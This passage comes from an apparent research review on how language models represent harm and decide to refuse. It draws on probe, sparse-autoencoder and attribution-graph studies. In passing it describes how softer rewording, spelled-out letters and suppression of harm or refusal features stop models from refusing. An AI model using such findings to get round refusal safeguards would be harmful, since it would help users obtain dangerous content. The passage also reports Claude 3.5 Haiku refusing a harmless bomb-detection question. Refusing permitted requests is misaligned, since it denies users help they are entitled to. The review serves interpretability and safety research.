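The fine-tuning result is good evidence that the concept of harm isn't just a tendency to refuse. It is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction read before the fine-tuning. Training could have turned off a free-standing switch, or weakened the connection between harm and a refusal direction that used to read it. Either change would leave the harm representation in place.

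### Wording as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that the harm direction responds to harm, not to the vocabulary, grammar or punctuation typical of harmful test prompts.

Harm projections at the last instruction token may be especially vulnerable to confounding. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that these projections mostly reflected which token ended the instruction in most of the small models they examined. If the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, a difference in punctuation could be enough to separate them at this position.

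Probes trained to detect harmful requests may be responding to alarming words instead. XSTest, a common set of test prompts, includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on these requests and found that the probes wrongly flagged 40–80% as harmful. From this, the researchers concluded that the probes mainly learn trigger words and instruction patterns. Results were similar for probes on the first, middle and last layers, so choosing a different layer probably wouldn't have helped.

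*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reached the more moderate conclusion that its probes read beyond the words "only partly". On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than the words alone would allow. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

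High accuracy on the usual prompt collections is weak evidence that a direction represents harm. In a forum report on OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, harm directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions very well even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned what harm is. Rewriting the prompts in different vocabulary lowered the early scores considerably for some categories of harm.

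#### A study of commands and statements

Another forum study argued that grammar explains more of the refusal signal than danger does. It tested nine base and chat models, ranging from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. Its author wrote 20 groups of four sentences, each with a command and a statement about something harmful and a command and a statement about something neutral. One group contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a descriptive statement about each object. Commands and statements differ in register, the style of language suited to a particular purpose.

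The author projected all 80 sentences onto a proposed refusal direction and measured how much of the variation each factor explained. The measure was partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the variation due to one factor and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that none of the factors explains. Averaged over the models, the value was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. Register had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five. In 77% of the comparisons, the neutral sentence even scored higher than the harmful one.

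The forum study derived its refusal direction from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not by the usual method of Arditi and colleagues. It took the main axis of variation among the pairs at a middle layer, averaging over all the tokens. That direction might well track the difference between formal apologies and instructions, and have little to do with the model's decision to refuse. The study's result would be a serious problem for the idea that refusal directions are readouts of harm concepts if it had used the usual direction.

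A refusal signal can depend strongly on register without being faulty. A model could refuse a command to write a bomb-making tutorial, while a general statement about bombs may contain no request to refuse, so even a perfect measure of harmful requests would distinguish between them. The small, often reversed effect of content among the commands is more troubling.

The author tried to fix this with a second direction, based on 20 pairs of commands that differed only in content. Register still dominated, with a value of 0.613 compared with 0.006 for content, and the author suggested that models may not represent harm along a single direction. However, the second direction also came from principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which data vary most. This analysis usually subtracts the average first, which would remove the part that all the harmful-minus-neutral differences share.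 A difference in means keeps that part, so it would have been a fairer test.

#### Matching prompts for surface features

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) made the wording of harmful and harmless prompts as similar as possible by combining a fixed set of sentence templates with pairs of harmful and benign actions of the same length. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe using only surface features scored 0.54, while a probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 0.99.

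Falcon-Mamba passes information between tokens through a running state instead of the attention used in transformers. But a probe that Bosco and Srinivasan trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, also scored 1.00 on the matched prompts after they rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations. This would be hard to explain if each model had picked up its own accidental cues.

The matched pairs still have to differ in the words for the action, because one action is harmful and the other isn't. A probe could therefore learn which actions in its training examples are dangerous without learning anything more general. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the hardest category of XSTest out of the training data, the score fell to 0.78. This is well above chance, so the probe had learned something that carried over to an unfamiliar category, but it generalizes less well than the near-perfect scores suggest.

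Their probe detected harm well, but amplifying its direction didn't control refusal, whereas amplifying the difference in means at the same kind of site did. This is also evidence that harm and refusal are distinct concepts, but it is weaker than the evidence from the inversion task because classifiers often find directions with little causal influence.

Researchers can use matched prompts to study refusals as well as probes. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) withdrew a "separate feature" interpretation and reported a preregistered experiment that varied harm and alarming wording independently. Refusal depended mainly on harm, though alarming wording also had a smaller effect on benign requests.

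Karne makes the opposite comparison, using three versions of each request that differ in wording but not in intent. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their blunt version but answered in a softer one, the harm signal at the last instruction token was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version. The refusal signal was also lower. Two independent graders judged at least one of the answers harmful for 86% of these requests, so the softer versions weren't simply milder requests.

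Karne then tested the effect of wording directly in Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Karne calculated the average shift in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt versions of the requests, and added it to the activations on indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. About half of the effect remained after Karne removed the part of the shift along the guard's harm direction, and a shift calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well.

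The guard result shows that a network can treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. It doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in Gemma, because a guard's verdict is different from a chat model's refusal. If Gemma does the same, its refusal direction could closely follow its internal harm signal and still respond to how bluntly a request is worded, because the harm signal would itself partly measure bluntness.

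## Tracing refusal back to concept features with sparse autoencoders

The harm and refusal directions are averages over many prompts, so they can't show which concepts make a model refuse a particular request. Sparse autoencoders have features for many specific concepts, such as fraud or disease. Researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the projection onto the refusal direction, then change the feature and check whether refusal changes with it.

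### What could cause a refusal and what did

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) tried to trace refusal back to concept features with sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google chat model. They described refusal as a three-stage process. Early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers use it to produce the refusal text. The study focused on the first stage, whereas Arditi's earlier work had concentrated on the second.

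Lee and colleagues found the refusal direction $r$ as a difference in means at layer 15, at the last token of the chat template. Their refusal metric is the projection at that point:

$$R = x^{(15)}_{\text{last}} \cdot r$$

They then computed the gradient of $R$ at layer 5. The gradient, $\nabla R$, is a vector that records how much $R$ would change for a small change in each number of the layer 5 activation. If $d_i$ is the direction of SAE feature $i$, then

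$$g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla R$$

estimates how much $R$ would rise if a researcher added one unit of that feature. Each prompt token has its own gradient, so Lee and colleagues summed the scores over all the tokens and looked at the features with the highest totals.

In the toy networks, the unit's read vector determined which concept could trigger refusal. The gradient plays a similar role for the network between layers 5 and 15, and $g_i$ measures how well a concept aligns with it. Unlike a read vector, the gradient changes from prompt to prompt.

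The gradient score ignores whether the feature is active. A related quantity, attribution, takes this into account by multiplying the score by the feature's strength $a_i$ on the prompt:

$$\text{attr}_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla R)$$

The formula comes from Batson, Chen and Jones in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), who used it to attribute a model's preference for one answer over another to features. They gave an 18-layer model a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays and took the gradient of the difference between its scores for "basketball" and "golf". The feature with the highest attribution at the name "Jordan" responds to words such as "layup" and "point guard".

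Turning a feature off subtracts $a_i d_i$ from the activation, which lowers $R$ by about $a_i (d_i \cdot \nabla R)$. Attribution therefore estimates how much of the current value of $R$ depends on the feature being on.

To see how the two scores can disagree, suppose an activation has three numbers, one each for features representing money transfers, ordinary business and scams. The model refuses when $R = 0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.9x_3$ is above zero. The gradient of $R$ is (0.5, −0.3, 0.9). A question about getting a client to pay an invoice has the activation (2, 4, 0).

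| Feature | Strength $a_i$ | Gradient score $d_i \cdot \nabla R$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money transfers | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary business | 4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Scams | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The attributions add up to $R$ = −0.2, so the model answers. The scam feature has the highest gradient score, and adding one unit of it would raise $R$ to 0.7 and cause a refusal. But it isn't active, so its attribution is zero and removing it would change nothing. The model answers because the ordinary business feature, which has the lowest gradient score, lowers $R$ from 1.0 to −0.2.

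The gradient score finds features that could cause a refusal, while attribution finds features that contributed to the model's actual response. The gradient score was a reasonable choice for Lee and colleagues because they chose prompts that Gemma answers, so there was no refusal to explain. However, a feature it finds may play no part in the model's ordinary refusals.

### Three requests near the border

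Lee and colleagues wrote three prompts that they expected to fall near the border between refusal and compliance. These were requests for a strategy for hugging a person, instructions for running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to transfer money for a service. They took their features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models.

Many of the highest-scoring features represented concepts that would make the request harmful. For the hugging prompt, these included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The features with the most negative scores mostly represented innocent readings of a hug, such as social gestures, farewells and greetings.

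To test whether the features had the predicted effect, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time at layer 5. They usually set the strength to the highest activation on record for that feature, and steered only while the model was processing the prompt, not while it was writing the reply. Gemma then refused, and its stated reasons often matched the feature:

| Request | Feature added | Reason or topic in the refusal |
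|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content | The reply would be sexually explicit |
| Hugging a person | Domination | Hugging someone without consent is assault |
| Experiment on a bacterium | Infectious disease | The experiment involves a dangerous pathogen |
| Payment from a client | Scam | Scamming people is illegal and harmful |
| Payment from a client | Hiding | Concealing where money came from is often illegal |

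Steering along the refusal direction also made Gemma refuse, but with less specific reasons. Gemma declined to help with the client's payment while stating that asking for money in exchange for a service is legitimate. You would expect this if the scam feature changed how Gemma represented the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it refuse. The contrast was weaker for the bacterium prompt, where steering along the refusal direction also produced warnings about illness and dangerous bacteria.

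One reader objected that a model's stated reasons for refusing are circumstantial evidence about how it comes to refuse. Models seem to decide to refuse first and then write a justification, as when a model steered into refusing invents a reason not to explain how to make a teddy bear. The team agreed that such justifications are often unrelated to the real cause, but found it interesting that they matched the feature in these experiments.

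The objection limits what the wording of the refusals can show. Adding a scam feature to the prompt leaves information about scams in the activations, and later layers can use it for any purpose. The model might therefore have mentioned scams in its stated reason even if something else had caused the refusal. The effect on $R$ is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. For the hugging prompt, adding any of the top three features raised $R$ considerably, while randomly chosen features had a smaller effect.

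These results fit the readout hypothesis fairly well. Features for quite different harms all raised the same refusal signal, as they would if the model first combined them into a judgment that the request is harmful. But a switch with many triggers would respond in the same way, with fraud, disease and sexual content each connected to it separately. The top features also included the verb "pursue" and medical care, which are not harms. To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers would have to check whether the features act on refusal through a shared representation of harm.

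It is also unclear how general the results are. When another reader asked how the prompts had been chosen, Lee and colleagues replied that they were "very cherry-picked". The method seemed to work for prompts that a small conceptual change could push into refusal, and even then it was sensitive to phrasing. For prompts further from the border of refusal, the features it found were harder to interpret. The team had also picked layer 5 arbitrarily.

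The harm-reading toy network shows why a gradient can fail away from the border. Its unit adds to the refusal signal only when the number for harm exceeds 0.5. For a request with a harm value of 0.6, the gradient score for harm is 1. For a completely harmless request, the unit is off and a small increase in harm doesn't turn it on, so the score is 0, even though harm is the only thing that can make this network refuse. Lee and colleagues suspected a similar problem for requests that Gemma already refuses. The refusal metric may be saturated there, meaning it is so near its maximum that it hardly responds to small changes.

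### Suppressing harm features

Lee and colleagues added concepts to requests that Gemma would have answered. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing harm concepts in requests that the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refused. This comes closer to testing what a model's ordinary refusals depend on.

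They first had to decide which features represent harm and which represent refusal. Because automatic descriptions of features can be wrong, they sorted them by where they mattered instead:

1. In each layer, they took the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine with the refusal direction.
2. They ranked these candidates by attribution, using the probability that the reply begins with "I" as a stand-in for refusal, and kept the top 20.
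3. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, that the models refused more than 80% of the time.
4. They called the features that appeared on all seven lists refusal features, and the rest harm features.

This gave seven refusal features in Gemma and ten in Llama. The reasoning is that a mechanism for refusing should be the same for every kind of harm, while a concept such as drugs should matter only for some. The rule is sensible, but a general concept of harm would also appear on all seven lists, so Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature. One of their example refusal features in Llama has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict.

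Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the harm features and measured how much the refusal features fell at the template tokens, where they are usually strongest. If $A$ is the activation of the refusal features, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

As a control, they suppressed a random set of features 100 times as large.

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
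| Suppression of refusal features, harm features suppressed | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Suppression of refusal features, random features suppressed | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fall in probability of "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I", random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the refusal signal in both models. This is a more direct test of whether refusal depends on harm than measuring the angle between two directions, and the result is evidence against a switch that works independently of harm concepts.

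The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to negative values rather than zero, which goes further than ablation. They had also chosen the features partly for their similarity to the refusal direction, and the average cosine with it was 0.19 for the harm features and 0.23 for the refusal features. Pushing a harm feature below zero therefore also subtracts a little of the refusal direction, whereas a random feature would usually contain much less of it. A fairer control would have used unrelated features with the same cosine.

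The same choice could make the effect too small, because Yeo and colleagues' first step could have missed harm features perpendicular to the refusal direction, like the one in the harm-reading toy network. They acknowledged that their small feature sets may leave out features relevant to harm and refusal, so the remaining half of the signal could come from other harm features or from cues unrelated to harm.

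In another experiment, they suppressed the harm features for one category while holding the refusal features at their original values. In Llama, this did little to stop the model refusing. Suppressing the harm features did lower the probability of "I" when the refusal features were free to change, so harm seems to affect refusal in Llama mainly through the refusal features. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments measured refusal differently. The harm features had more effect in Gemma, where Yeo and colleagues thought some of them might influence refusal directly.

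The models also differed when harmful requests had innocent-sounding wording. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests that the models answered with explicit versions that they refused. The refusal features were 73% less active for the disguised requests in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama.

Llama's pattern resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks, where the harm signal stays high and the refusal signal falls. Gemma's is closer to Karne's finding that softer wording also weakens the harm signal. Yeo and colleagues suggested that Gemma's result occurs because SAE features tend to respond to particular tokens, and the disguised versions often replace the harmful verb.

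#### Two meanings of "harm feature"

*REINS* (2026) uses "harm feature" for something quite different. It describes a method for making models refuse more reliably by suppressing features that help the model produce harmful text and strengthening features that are active while it writes a refusal. Suppressing these harm features is meant to make a model refuse more, whereas the harm features in Yeo and colleagues' experiment help the model recognize a harmful request, and suppressing them made refusal less likely.

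Where researchers look for features also affects what they find. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasted refusals with wrong answers to break a refusal direction down into its SAE features. Most of the features concerned tone and wording, such as polite phrasing, official-sounding language and apologies. Only one wrote the opening token that carried the causal effect. This result describes what the direction consists of when the model is about to reply, so earlier features for fraud or disease could still have triggered it. Joad and colleagues also measured features at this late point, to compare different kinds of refusal.

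### Redundant features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some features that contribute to refusal are inactive on a harmful prompt and become active only when researchers suppress others. So if suppressing harm features left refusal unchanged, that would not be enough to conclude that refusal doesn't depend on harm.

Prakash and colleagues found that many of the features that seemed critical for refusing a prompt weren't active on it, including 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, but when they ablated only the active ones, the models often went back to refusing. The inactive features had apparently taken over, which researchers call the hydra effect.

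Redundancy complicates both attribution and ablation. A backup feature has zero attribution because $a_i$ is zero, so a list of the highest attributions will omit it. If a researcher ablates one harm feature and the model still refuses, a second feature may have carried the same information about harm. Refusal could then be a readout of harm even though no single harm feature is necessary for it.

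The evidence for this is weaker in Llama than in Gemma. After the ablation, 74% of the redundant features in Llama became active on formatting tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the beginning-of-text token. Attention in these models only carries information forward, so the first token can't contain anything about the request after it. Its features must have responded to the ablation itself rather than to the harm in the prompt. In Gemma, the redundant features became active on a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of the activity was on the first token.

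A second experiment also gave clearer results in Gemma than in Llama. Prakash and colleagues amplified the redundant features while the models answered ordinary requests. Asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called it potentially harmful, and at higher settings it refused to answer. Llama's replies became garbled, though they sometimes included the word "no".

Features can also be dispensable without any backup switching on, if each contributes only a little. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested features in GPT-2 that help the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. Ablating one feature lowered the model's preference for the right name when the feature responds to that name, and had almost no effect otherwise. Even with fifteen of these features ablated at once, the model was correct on 98% of prompts.

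### How much SAE attribution can prove

Attribution is quick because one backward pass through the network gives a score for every feature. The alternative is to change each feature in turn and run the model again. The cost of the shortcut is accuracy, since a gradient describes only small changes. For a change $\delta$ in the activation,

$$R(x + \delta) - R(x) = \nabla R \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

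where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution keeps the first term and drops the rest. Adding a feature at its highest recorded strength, as Lee and colleagues did, is a large change, for which the dropped terms could matter a great deal.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the effects of actual interventions and found a fairly weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (here $R$ is a correlation, not the refusal metric). *AtP* (2024) found that the estimates miss many causes because attention is saturated. When a head already gives almost all of its attention to one token, a small change has little effect, although a larger one might redirect the attention completely.

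Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, it was 7% of the range of true effects on a number-comparison task, but 52% on a test of factual knowledge. The error came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change. Adding the second term of the equation reduced the error on the factual test only to 43%. None of these tests involved refusal, but they suggest that attribution's accuracy varies a lot between tasks.

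SAEs add another source of error, because a small change in an activation can change which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in three small language models. The SAEs in the main experiments keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. In 74–89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer.

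A standard attribution graph estimates the connections between features in different layers, assuming that the same features remain active. In one pair of SAEs, its median error was 74% of the true change. Li reduced this to 12% by predicting every feature's new score and then selecting the active features again. However, these more accurate estimates were worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task.

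These errors do limited damage to the refusal studies. Lee and colleagues used gradients only to choose features, then steered the model with those features. Yeo and colleagues used attribution to select features, but ran the model again to measure the suppression. Bad estimates could have made both teams miss important features, but wouldn't have created the effects they measured afterward.

#### What the dictionary leaves out

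An SAE's features also don't add up to the whole activation. If $\varepsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

$$x \cdot \nabla R = b \cdot \nabla R + \sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla R) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla R$$

The last term is the contribution of everything the dictionary leaves out. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can contribute a lot to refusal if it lies along the gradient, so the share of variance an SAE explains isn't a good guide to how much of refusal it explains.

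Yeo and colleagues checked how well SAEs for Gemma preserve the refusal direction. For the SAEs in their main experiments, which were trained on the base model, the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction was 0.86. Further training on chat data raised the cosine to 0.98. The SAEs in the main experiments therefore lost some of the refusal signal, and better ones might have revealed other features.

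A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the model's own concepts, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, SAEs could easily miss concepts for rare kinds of harm.

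Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on automated interpretability tests (0.87 compared with 0.90) and about the same on tests of whether changing a feature changes the right fact (0.73 compared with 0.72). So a feature can have a plausible description and a fitting effect on the output without being a unit that the model uses. Steering with the scam feature shows that its direction affects refusal, but that direction may not represent a separate concept in the model.

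The features an SAE finds also depend on how it was trained. It may split one concept among several narrower features. Gemma's separate features for "scam" and "fake" are a likely example, since both respond to fraud. Suppressing one would leave the other in place, and each would receive only part of the attribution for fraud. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an earlier study found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yeo and colleagues reported repeating their experiments with SAEs trained from other starting points.

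#### What the labels mean

Names such as "scam" and "infectious disease" come from public descriptions that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. These descriptions are often useful but can be wrong. The description of one feature for the bacterium prompt mentioned protests and law enforcement, but when Lee and colleagues read the examples, they found that the feature responded most strongly to words related to death. Another feature's description was too vague for them to interpret. A reader who looked through its examples suggested that it represents a complicated process leading to a terrible outcome, which would explain its effect on refusal.

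In a 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found that feature descriptions had misled them in a case of refusal because the example texts were too narrow. Prakash and colleagues assigned Llama's features to categories of harm in two ways, first using the harmful prompts that activated each feature and then using the judgments of three people who read its description and top examples. The two methods agreed only 13% of the time.

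Even the most influential features may have mixed meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested whether each feature responds to a single concept, and the most influential quarter scored slightly lower than the rest (61.8% versus 64.1%). The difference is small, but it contradicts the expectation that the most influential features would be the clearest.

The most important uncertainty about what refusal depends on is whether a feature responds to a concept or a word. A feature labeled "scam" might respond to any description of fraud, or mostly to the word "scam" and its synonyms. The second case would fit a switch better than a readout. Some of the features that Lee and colleagues found may still be close to individual words, because layer 5 is early in a 26-layer model. Researchers could check by measuring each feature on fraudulent requests that avoid such words and on harmless questions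 that use them, such as how to report a scam.

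## What attribution graphs show about refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lee and colleagues' steering experiments couldn't show whether features for different harms trigger refusal separately or through a shared representation of harm. Researchers at Anthropic have traced some of the steps between such features and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

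### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the residual stream at one point, so it can't show how one feature produces another. A transcoder is a similar network that reads the residual stream just before the model's neurons act and learns to predict what they will add to it. Its features therefore have read and write vectors, like the units in the toy networks.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. If feature $i$ reads from layer $\ell_i$ with read vector $w_i$, and has a write vector $v_i^{(\ell)}$ for each layer it writes to, then

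$$a_i = \text{JumpReLU}(w_i \cdot x^{(\ell_i)}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i:\ \ell_i \le \ell} a_i\, v_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(\ell)}$ is the predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

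The researchers then replace the neurons with these features for one particular prompt. The predictions are imperfect (the normalized error for Haiku was 21.7%), so they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions:

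$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how closely the output of feature $s$ matches the input that feature $t$ responds to, including anything that attention heads carry from one token to another. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the next token of the reply. Researchers usually remove about 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. They also group features with similar meanings.

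Suppose a feature for harmful requests activates when its input exceeds 1.8. A danger feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, a feature for chat conversations contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes 0.1. The total is 2.4, so the harmful-request feature is active. Without the danger feature the total would be 0.9, and without the chat feature it would be 1.6, so the harmful-request feature needs both to activate.

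An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, which might produce the same output in a different way. Researchers therefore suppress features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, but the predictions became much less accurate many layers downstream. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which combines graphs of small open models' responses to messages about suicide, more cautiously describes the result as showing which concepts recur, not what causes the responses.

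### From a specific danger to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, but it would write an advertisement for either substance alone, so neither word was enough to trigger a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from the word "I", which usually begins Haiku's apologies. Features for words such as "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the dangers of mixing them. These activated "harmful request" features, then features for an assistant refusing, and finally features that produce the word "I". The last few groups overlapped somewhat. The graph also contained features for warning the user, which the refusal features suppressed. They suspected that post-training had pushed Haiku so strongly toward its standard apology that the apology displaced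 a warning, which might have been more appropriate.

They then suppressed three groups of features in turn:

| Features suppressed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Wrote the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Wrote something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | Warned the user immediately instead of apologizing |

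The first result is good evidence that this refusal depended on Haiku's internal representation of a specific danger. If the words themselves had directly triggered the refusal, Haiku should still have refused with that representation suppressed. The later warning probably appeared because the researchers suppressed the features only on the prompt, so the features could become active again once Haiku had written the two words itself.

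Suppressing the harmful request features stopped Haiku from refusing, but it still used information about the danger, so those features don't contain everything the model represents about harm. The third result shows that representing a danger isn't sufficient for a refusal. If refusal is a readout, it seems to depend on a representation like "a user is asking me for something harmful", which is narrower than harm in general.

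These interventions set the features to negative multiples of their original strength, a larger change than ablation. The method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in nearby layers, so Lindsey and colleagues treated changes in the model's responses as the most important evidence.

### A shared route for many harms

To find out whether other refusals work in the same way, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature affects another across all prompts. The simplest estimate, $V_{s \to t}$, is the dot product of what feature $s$ writes and what feature $t$ reads. With millions of features, however, many pairs have large values by accident, even if they are never active together. The researchers corrected for this by using

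$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. This gives more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for assassination, criminals and blackmail are upstream of a general harmful request feature, and refusal features are downstream of it. In attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test collection, several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these features had strong global connections to one another. Their write vectors formed several loose clusters, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

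This is the strongest evidence so far that different harms converge on shared features before they affect refusal. But the correction for accidental connections may exaggerate the pattern. Features for blackmail and for harmful requests are likely to be active in the same texts, which raises the score of the connection between them even if its weight is small. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small weights received high scores in this way.

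Lindsey and colleagues hypothesized that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general harmful request features, which trigger refusal. They based this partly on where the features were active. Features for particular harms were mostly active in text resembling pretraining data, while the harmful request features were mostly active in human-assistant conversations. They also found very few refusal features in feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data.

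Neither observation directly compares Haiku before and after fine-tuning. A dictionary can only learn features that are active in its training texts, and ordinary web pages and books contain few examples of an assistant refusing a request. A dictionary trained on them would therefore contain few refusal features even if the base model already had them. The hypothesis is still plausible. If it is correct, refusal is a readout that fine-tuning built from concepts the model already had.

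#### Were the earlier directions really about refusal?

Lindsey and colleagues also suggested that the refusal directions in earlier work may correspond to "a generalized representation of harm" instead of refusal itself. Suppressing harmful request features had stopped Haiku from refusing, much as ablating a refusal direction does in other models. They noted in a footnote, however, that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than those models, so researchers may have to intervene further upstream to stop it from refusing. If so, the earlier directions could still represent refusal.

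They also observed that harmful request features in Haiku were often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the start of the assistant's turn, which makes the suggestion more credible. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations at the corresponding template tokens in other models. If those models have similar features there, a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts would include them.

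On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues' inversion task suggests that at least some refusal directions don't mainly represent harm. The two findings are compatible if the directions researchers have called refusal directions represent harm to different degrees, depending on the prompts, layer and token used to find them.

### A harmless question that Haiku refused

Haiku sometimes refuses harmless requests. In April 2025, Chen and Lindsey of Anthropic reported that when they asked it how to detect a bomb, it gave sensible safety advice, such as not touching anything suspicious. When they asked again with spaces between the letters of "bomb", it refused to give advice about creating explosives, which they hadn't asked for.

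The researchers found this case by studying Haiku's refusal of a harmful request that also had the word "bomb" spelled out. When Haiku refused a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions, the graph ran through features for making a bomb. The graph for the spelled-out version lacked those features, and features for "bomb" connected directly to harmful request features. This suggested that what the user wanted to do with the bomb had little effect on Haiku's refusal, and Haiku's response to the harmless question confirmed the prediction.

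The graph didn't explain why Haiku refused. A feature for "bomb" seemed to promote the harmful request features, but it was more active on the normally written question about detection, which Haiku answered. When Chen and Lindsey disregarded that feature and traced the harmful request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture.

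They speculated that the spaced letters resembled jailbreaks that Haiku had learned in training to refuse. They found no direct evidence for this, such as a feature for obscured text that fed the harmful request features. If they are right, post-training linked refusal to a cue that often accompanies harmful requests, as the switch hypothesis predicts.

However, the unexplained signal seems to have reached refusal through the harmful request features, so refusal may still have been a readout of an incorrect internal classification. That depends on what the features represent. Researchers named them after texts in which a user makes a harmful request to an assistant, but assistants refuse most such requests, so a feature for "requests that I refuse" would be active in many of the same texts. The inversion task could help distinguish the two by testing whether Haiku also judges the spelled-out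 question harmful when it doesn't have to answer it.

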